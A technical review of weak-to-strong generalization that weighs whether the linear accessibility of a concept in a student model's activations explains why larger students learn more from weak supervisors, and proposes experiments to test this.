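The theorem guarantees progress only in a tiny region. For three example functions, the region's radius is between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees, so pretraining must already have brought the student very close to the target. Yao and colleagues note that this is a worst-case figure and say that their simulations show a region of about 50 degrees. That number follows from their choice to set ρ to 0.65 in the simulations, which puts the student 49.5 degrees from the target after pretraining. The conditions for progress held at that angle in two of the three settings, but the simulations didn't search for the edge of the region.

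The theorem also bounds the student's distance from the target without comparing it to the supervisor's, so it doesn't by itself prove that the student gets closer than the supervisor.

Probe accuracy doesn't measure ρ, so the checkpoint correlations are hard to use as evidence for the theory. ρ describes whether the direction of greatest variation matches the target, but a probe can read a concept perfectly even if ρ is near zero. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude more generally that high probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation, and they recommend also reporting how much of the activations' variation lies along the concept.

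The theory assumes that the average slope of f is zero, so a least-squares linear fit to the correct labels would be flat in every direction, even at ρ = 1. The main simulations depart from this assumption because they use f(z) = z³ − 3z, whose average slope is zero only if z has a variance of 1. At ρ = 0.7, the variance of z is 8.35.

Other theories give the weak labels a larger role. In Awano and Suzuki's theory, pretraining supplies only a subspace, and the student has to find the direction from the weak labels. If the subspace has 100 dimensions, a random direction in it has an alignment of about 1/√100, or 0.1, with the target, so this student would start out much less aligned with the target than a good supervisor. The theory does not guarantee that the student ends up better aligned than the supervisor.

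A student can outperform its supervisor without pretraining. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) proved this in *From Linear to Nonlinear* for a nonlinear student network with random starting weights and a linear supervisor. Yao and colleagues accept such results and limit their claim to large language models.

### Prediction without a time trend

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) avoids the problem of shared trends by comparing 70 kinds of fact within each of 11 finished models. For each kind, Mehri and Schütze replaced the answers with arbitrary words, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. After a model learned that Paris goes with "crab" in a fictional book, they tested whether it also matched Munich with "crab" without being told that the words stood for continents.

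Before this training, they measured how well a linear probe could read the original answers, such as the continent, from the subject's activations. They chose the probe's layer by cross-validation within the training examples, then fine-tuned all the model's weights.

Across the 70 kinds of fact, probe accuracy correlated with later accuracy on new subjects at between 0.87 and 0.92 in every model. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for the numbers of answers and training subjects, how often the subjects appeared in a large text corpus, and how well the model could state the original facts. The model's ability to state the facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74 before controls.

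The models' mistakes also matched the probe's top answers more often than chance. When a model gave the wrong word for a new subject, Mehri and Schütze translated the word back into the original answer it stood for. That answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5% of errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. For the pretrained model's own top three, the figures were 11.5% and 7.3%.

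This experiment gives better evidence than the checkpoint correlations do that accessibility predicts what full fine-tuning will generalize. But the training labels were correct, and every model learned them perfectly. A student with a weak supervisor does best if it does not learn all of the supervisor's labels. The experiment would be easy to adapt to this case by having a small model supply the labels, including its mistakes.

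Accessibility cannot be the only factor, because the supervisor matters too. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor. The accessibility of the concept to the student was therefore constant, yet the student's error changed. They could predict it without any labels from

‖P_s(I − P_w)‖

Here P_s and P_w describe the patterns that the student and the supervisor can fit using the main directions of variation in their activations. The expression is large when the student can easily fit patterns that the supervisor misses. The student can then reproduce the supervisor's errors, and does worse.

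The measure correlated strongly with student error across three sets of experiments, including one in which Qwen-7B was fully fine-tuned on labels from 28 smaller models. In that experiment, the final layer alone predicted student error less well than activations from across the model, so final-layer probes may not be the best predictor for fully fine-tuned students.

### Designing a stronger test

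A convincing test would have to show that accessibility improves predictions for students it has not been fitted to, beyond what training time and general ability already predict. It could work as follows:

1. Choose several model families, tasks and supervisors in advance. Include supervisors that make different kinds of error.
2. Measure accessibility before any weak-label training, at several layers and label counts. Use examples that appear in neither the weakly labelled set nor the test set, and choose the layer by cross-validation.
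3. Train one student by fine-tuning all its weights on the weak labels, and another with the backbone frozen. Report them separately.
4. Train a ceiling from each checkpoint, and record how well the checkpoint does the task when prompted, before any training. This is the closest practical equivalent of the student's starting distance.
5. Remove the time trend from both measures and correlate what is left.
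6. Fit the prediction on some model families and test it on others.

In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) provide a useful template for the fifth step, though they studied a different question. They tested whether a gradient-based measure tracks the gap between training and validation accuracy during fine-tuning. The measure and the gap were positively correlated in all 90 of their language-model runs, and in 89 after they removed a linear time trend. They also checked that changes in the two from one epoch to the next were related.

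Removing a straight-line trend would not be enough for the checkpoint data, because two curves that both rise for ten checkpoints and then stay flat for forty would still have the same hump. Researchers should also try removing a trend in the logarithm of training tokens, correlate the changes between checkpoints, and analyse the plateau separately.

*Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) used 25 copies of BERT that differed only in their random seed to test whether the structure of their representations predicted performance on later tasks. A similar test could compare probe scores with student accuracy across 25 seeds of one language model, all stopped at the same step. A correlation could not then come from differences in size, data or training time. The differences between seeds might be small, however, so the test would need large test sets and several students per seed.

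The final step could compare two predictions of student accuracy. The first would use only evaluation loss, the logarithm of training tokens and the supervisor's accuracy:

student accuracy = a + b₁(loss) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃(supervisor accuracy)

The second would add a term for accessibility. Researchers would fit both to, say, Pythia and two other families, then predict the results for OLMo. If the second has a clearly smaller prediction error, and the same holds when they leave out each of the other families in turn, accessibility carries information that the simpler measures lack.

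They should then repeat the comparison with the ceiling's accuracy added to both predictions. If accessibility no longer improves the prediction, it only indicates how well a checkpoint can learn the task, not how well it learns from weak labels in particular. If accessibility still improves the prediction, it is a better candidate for the kind of salience Burns and colleagues meant.

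## Deciding whether accessibility explains the advantage of larger students

Larger students often learn more from the same weak supervisor, and most concepts are easier to read in larger models. The accessibility explanation is that the larger student does better because it already represents the concept in a more readable form. Burns and colleagues supplied the first evidence for this, but their results also fit several other explanations.

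### What the explanation requires

The explanation is correct only if all of these claims are true:

- Before any training on weak labels, the concept is more accessible in larger students.
- Among students of the same size, those in which the concept is more accessible learn more from weak labels.
- This effect is large enough to account for most of the advantage of larger students.

There is good evidence for the first claim. Wu and Wei found that larger models have lower probe errors and need fewer labels, and Marks and Tegmark found that truth probes transfer better in larger models. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the checkpoints Yao and colleagues compared differed in much more than accessibility. Testing the third claim requires knowing the size of the effect, which nobody seems to have measured.

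The advantage of larger students also depends on the task. Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. On 22 language tasks, PGR rose with student size and was often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR fell as student size increased. When students had to predict which of two ChatGPT responses people preferred, PGR was usually about 10%. If accessibility explains the advantage of larger students, it should also explain the decline on chess puzzles. Perhaps the best move does not become much more readable in larger models, or perhaps the supervisor's mistakes become more readable too. The language-model probes covered only language tasks, so they don't show whether either is true.

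### Probes before and after weak training

Burns and colleagues tested whether training on weak labels changes how readable the correct answer is. They averaged these accuracies over a subset of the language tasks:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the base model, trained on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe trained on correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

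Both probes learned from correct labels, so the six-point difference between them must come from the activations. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answer easier to read from the activations, enough to close 60% of the accuracy gap between the first probe and fine-tuning on correct labels. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the weakly trained student, so some of the student's mistakes arose in the final step from activations to answer.

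This supports a connection between accessibility and learning from weak labels, but it complicates the explanation. Accessibility is supposed to be a property the student has before training, but here the training changed it.

The 72% may also understate how readable the answer was in the base model. The probes read only the final activations, and concepts are often easier to read in the middle layers. Before fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues replaced the model's output layer with a two-answer classifier, so the last layers no longer had to predict the next token. If a probe on a middle layer of the base model would have scored 78%, fine-tuning on weak labels may only have carried existing information to the final layer. If probes on every layer would have scored 72% or less, the fine-tuning created a more readable representation.

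Probing each layer before and after weak training would distinguish these cases. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on an unrelated two-answer task would also help. If the probe improved as much in that copy, the weak labels would have contributed little beyond adapting the model to the two-answer format.

### What the size comparisons show

Burns and colleagues reported probe accuracy by student size, but only as plots in an appendix. In that experiment, the supervisors and students were all linear probes on frozen models, and a probe trained on correct labels served as the ceiling. Burns and colleagues did not test whether a base model's probe accuracy predicted the fine-tuned student's results.

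They also ran a small version of this experiment with image classifiers. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older network with 56.6% accuracy. The students were linear probes on two models trained on unlabeled images.

| Student | Correct labels | Weak labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 60.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 74.9% | 64.2% | 41.5% |

The first column of results directly measures linear accessibility. The image classes were 11.2 points more accessible in ViT-B/8 than in the other student, and its accuracy with weak labels was 3.5 points higher, but its PGR was lower. Accessibility may therefore help to explain a student's accuracy without explaining its PGR. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were just two students and they also differed in architecture and training time.

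Later studies cover parts of the question. Yao and colleagues varied accessibility at a fixed size, and Xue and colleagues kept the student fixed and varied the supervisor. Wu and Wei measured accessibility across sizes but did not train students on weak labels. No later study appears to report both accessibility and weak-label results for the same students across a wide range of sizes.

#### Copying the supervisor's errors

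Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their supervisors, especially on examples that the supervisor had got wrong. They found this on language tasks, chess and response preferences. The result surprised them because larger models have more capacity to fit the labels, including the wrong ones.

It is tempting to conclude that larger students do better because they copy fewer errors. But on a task with two possible answers, this is partly a restatement of the result. Let q be the supervisor's accuracy. Let r be how often the student agrees with the supervisor when the supervisor is right, and e how often it agrees when the supervisor is wrong. Then

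student accuracy = q·r + (1 − q)(1 − e)

If q is 0.7 and r is 0.92, reducing e from 0.75 to 0.55 raises the student's accuracy from 72% to 78%. Copying fewer errors is one of the two ways a student can be more accurate, so we still need to explain why the larger student copies fewer. The concept may be easier to read in the larger student, or the supervisor's errors may be harder to read.

#### Prompting

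On seven of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. Prompts with no examples or five correctly labelled examples gave poor results at most model sizes. In the largest models, prompting with five correctly labelled examples was competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks. When the examples had weak labels instead, prompting the largest students matched or beat plain fine-tuning on weak labels.

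The largest models must therefore have had most of the necessary ability already. This fits the accessibility explanation, but prompting also depends on how well a model follows instructions and learns from examples, both of which improve with size. A small model could fail to use a concept when prompted even if the concept is easy to read from it.

### The concept against the supervisor's errors

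A student can learn the concept, the supervisor's errors or a mixture of both. What it learns may therefore depend on relative accessibility, meaning how readable the concept is compared with whatever predicts the errors.

Suppose a supervisor labels statements as true or false and is wrong on 20% of them. Half of the statements are true, and 40% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones are long.

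If the errors are random, the supervisor assigns the label "true" to 80% of the true statements and 20% of the false ones. Most labels in each class are still correct, so with plenty of labels a probe can classify every statement correctly if truth is perfectly readable. But the noise shrinks the difference between the two classes' average activations to 0.6 of its original size, so a mass-mean probe needs roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many labels as it would with correct labels.

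Now suppose the supervisor instead calls every long statement true:

| Statement | Share | Supervisor's label |
|---|---|---|
| True, short | 30% | True |
| True, long | 20% | True |
| False, short | 30% | False |
| False, long | 20% | True |

The supervisor is still 80% accurate. If the student's activations contain no information about length, the probe again learns to classify every statement correctly, because the supervisor labels most false statements false. But suppose length is readable too. With truth and length each coded as 0 or 1, the score

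truth + length − 0.5

is positive exactly when the supervisor says "true". A probe that fits the labels perfectly will copy every error, and its accuracy will be 80%. PGR falls from 100% to zero even though truth is equally readable in both cases.

The length of training also matters. Let truth be c = 1 or −1, with a scale of a in the activations, and let length be ℓ = 1 or 0, with a scale of b. If the activations are centred and the probe's weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent gives a score proportional to

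0.30a²c + 0.12b²(ℓ − 0.4)

This ranks every true statement above every false one as long as b is less than about 2.2 times a. More training then fits the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when students were much larger than their supervisors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have given a PGR 15 points higher than at the end of training, but finding that moment requires correct labels.

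#### Evidence that readable errors matter

Burns and colleagues tested the two kinds of error with probes on one model's activations for science questions. The supervisor could use only some of the entries in each activation vector, while the student could use all of them. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor's answers exactly, and it improved on them very little. With random errors at the same rate instead, the student was substantially more accurate than its labels.

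In another experiment, they made the supervisor's answer trivial to read by adding it to every prompt, as in "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with a training method that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers.

The added sentence presumably left the concept about as readable as before, although nobody tested this with a probe. If it did, concept accessibility alone cannot determine how well a student learns from weak labels. The training method also matters, since it raised PGR from 0.2 to 0.8 with the original prompts.

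An example from Xue and colleagues shows which errors a student copies. The supervisor predicts a target y from a signal that mixes y with unrelated noise ζ:

√0.6 y + √0.4 ζ

The student's main representation contains y but not ζ. The supervisor's mean squared error is 0.4 and the student's is 0.16, even though the student fits its training labels almost perfectly. The student copies the part of the supervisor's error that lies along y but not the part along ζ. By the same calculation, if the student could read ζ as easily as y, it would copy the whole error and its own error would also be 0.4.

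Other work on competing features supports the same conclusion. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which two image features predicted the label equally well, and networks usually favoured the one that was more linearly readable before training. *What shapes feature representations?* reports that networks sometimes favour an easier feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends Lovering and colleagues' work on this bias to reinforcement learning.

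Larger models may lose their advantage if the supervisor's errors also become easier to read. Burns and colleagues warn that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, including their mistakes. Their students had not trained on small language models' outputs the way models train on human text, so copying the supervisor's errors may have been unusually hard for them.

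### Rival explanations

#### Higher ceilings

A larger student can be more accurate than a smaller one at the same PGR because its ceiling is higher. The higher ceiling cannot fully explain the larger students' advantage on the language tasks, where PGR rose with size. It could explain any gain in accuracy on chess, where PGR fell.

#### Knowledge from the supervisor

A student may also learn facts or skills that it lacked. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students with 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from supervisors with 1 to 3 billion. They used 15 of the same language tasks and compared each student with a copy trained on correct labels.

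The weakly trained student was right in 71.9% of the cases where the copy was right and the supervisor wrong, and in 42.2% of the cases where the supervisor was right and the copy wrong. The paper attributes the second figure to knowledge from the supervisor, which the student's own representations could not explain.

That figure needs a baseline. If the tasks had two possible answers, as in the original study, the weakly trained student could be right on some of these examples just because two training runs rarely make identical mistakes. A second copy trained on correct labels would show how often this happens.

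If students do gain knowledge from supervisors, the usual ceiling for PGR, the copies' accuracy, is too low. On average, the supervisors were 79.2% accurate, the students 82.5% and the copies 86.3%, which gives a PGR of 46%. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining its own knowledge with the supervisor's could reach 89.2%, and using that as the ceiling lowers PGR to 33%.

Students also gained more on tasks where their initial mistakes differed more from the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity of mistakes and gain was −0.85, which weakened to −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. A larger student might therefore do better partly because its mistakes are less like a small supervisor's.

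#### Answers seen in pretraining

Questions much like those in the language tasks probably appeared in the GPT-4 family's pretraining data, and larger models may have retained more of the answers. Retaining them could itself make a concept more accessible in a larger model, so this is not necessarily an alternative to the accessibility explanation. However, the overlap with pretraining data makes the results a poorer guide to tasks whose answers no human has written down.

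The image experiment suggests that such exposure is not necessary. Its students had seen no class labels in pretraining but still recovered 42% and 58% of the gap.

#### Differences in training

In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) proved that a student in a linear model can outperform its supervisor by compensating for the supervisor's insufficient regularization (any pressure towards simpler solutions). This requires no difference in how readable the concept is. Early stopping also acts as regularization, so if larger students stop training at a different point, a comparison across sizes could confuse the effect of regularization with that of readability.

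#### Features learned during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning may build a readable representation that the base model lacked. Awano and Suzuki's theory shows how this could happen when the student at first has information only about a subspace containing the concept's direction.

In their network, each hidden neuron has a direction of its own. Let z be its alignment with the concept's direction, where 1 is a perfect match. In an s-dimensional subspace, z typically starts near 1/√s. Early in training, each step multiplies it by roughly the same factor:

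new z ≈ (1 + ηk)z

Here η is the learning rate, and k depends on the concept and the neuron. A small initial alignment can therefore grow exponentially.

Awano and Suzuki simulated this with 1,024 input dimensions and a subspace of 128, so a typical neuron started with an alignment of about 0.09. Neurons that met the theory's starting conditions reached about 0.95 during a 10,000-step run. Neurons for a second task kept nearly all their alignment with that task.

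A probe on the hidden neurons would probably read the concept much better after this training than before, as in the rise from 72% to 78%, so low initial accessibility at one layer would not prevent a student from learning. The size of the subspace, s, would matter more. The number of examples needed grows roughly as s^(3/2), so halving s would reduce that number by about 65%. Larger models might have smaller subspaces for many concepts, but the theory does not relate s to model size.

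The theory also differs from the original experiments in that the student generates its own training inputs and the training method transforms the supervisor's outputs before using them. The theory's result is about the directions of the hidden neurons, not the accuracy of the final answers.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning often changes less than this. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), removing 5 to 15 neurons from a fine-tuned model improved its performance on the original task and reduced it on the new one. Fine-tuning had made a small change and left most of the original ability intact. It is still unclear which account fits weak-to-strong training better, and the answer may depend on the task.

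### A test of mediation

In statistics, accessibility would *mediate* the effect of size if size changed accessibility and accessibility in turn changed what the student learns. The part of the size advantage that works through accessibility is

(rise in accessibility with size) × (effect of accessibility at fixed size)

Suppose a student ten times as large is 6 points more accurate after weak training, and its probe accuracy before that training was 8 points higher. If experiments at a fixed size show that each point of probe accuracy adds half a point to the student's accuracy, accessibility accounts for 4 of the 6 points.

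#### Measuring the students

The test should use several sizes from one model family, such as Pythia, and the same weak labels for every student. Researchers would measure concept accessibility before weak training and train a ceiling model for each student, as they would when comparing checkpoints.

They would also measure how readable the supervisor's errors are. To do this, they should train one probe on only the true statements to predict which ones the supervisor got wrong, and another on only the false statements. A probe trained to predict the supervisor's labels could score well just by reading the concept. In the example with long statements, the probe on the false statements would have an AUROC of 1 if length were readable, and 0.5 if the supervisor's errors were random.

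After weak training, they would record each student's accuracy, its PGR and how often it copied errors.

#### Matching students of different size

A late checkpoint of a small model may have the same probe accuracy as an early checkpoint of a large one. Training both on the same weak labels would show whether the larger student still does better.

The match should cover probe accuracy, the number of labels needed, the share of the activations' variation that lies along the concept, and transfer to other datasets. Probe accuracy alone is not enough, because Kutluozen and colleagues show that even random features can give high accuracy if there are enough of them. In the example with long statements, the scales a and b also affected what the student learned first, although a well-trained probe would have been equally accurate at any scale.

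#### Changing accessibility at a fixed size

One method is to continue training the student to predict text from the task, without labels. Burns and colleagues did this with ChatGPT conversations, leaving out which responses people preferred. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. They intended this training to make the task more salient, but they did not report whether a probe improved. Some of the responses may also have come from people or stronger models, so the text could have taught the students something new.

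Researchers can also weaken the concept's direction in the student's activations throughout weak training, and weaken an unrelated direction in a control student. Full fine-tuning may rebuild the concept elsewhere, so they should use a probe to check that it stays less readable.

Researchers can separately vary how readable the errors are by adding the supervisor's answer to some of the prompts, or by comparing random errors with rule-based ones at the same error rate. Concept accessibility should stay the same in these comparisons.

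#### Interpreting the outcomes

| Outcome | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Matched students do equally well, and changing accessibility at a fixed size changes their results by the expected amount | Accessibility explains most of the size advantage |
| Larger students still do better after matching | Size also works through something else |
| Changing accessibility at a fixed size has no effect | Accessibility rises with size but does not cause the advantage |
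| The advantage disappears only after matching on the readability of errors as well | Relative accessibility matters |
| Accessibility raises the ceiling and the student's accuracy, but not PGR | It helps students learn from any labels, not weak labels in particular |

The answer could differ between tasks, so researchers should report each task separately before averaging. Chess would be a particularly useful test because larger students had lower PGR there.

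Noise in the probe scores would bias the result against accessibility. If a regression includes both size and a noisy measure of accessibility, the estimated effect of size will include some of accessibility's effect. Repeating the probes on separate sets of examples would show how noisy the scores are and allow a correction. A remaining effect of size would therefore be strong evidence against the accessibility explanation if it were large and survived the correction, but only weak evidence if it were small.
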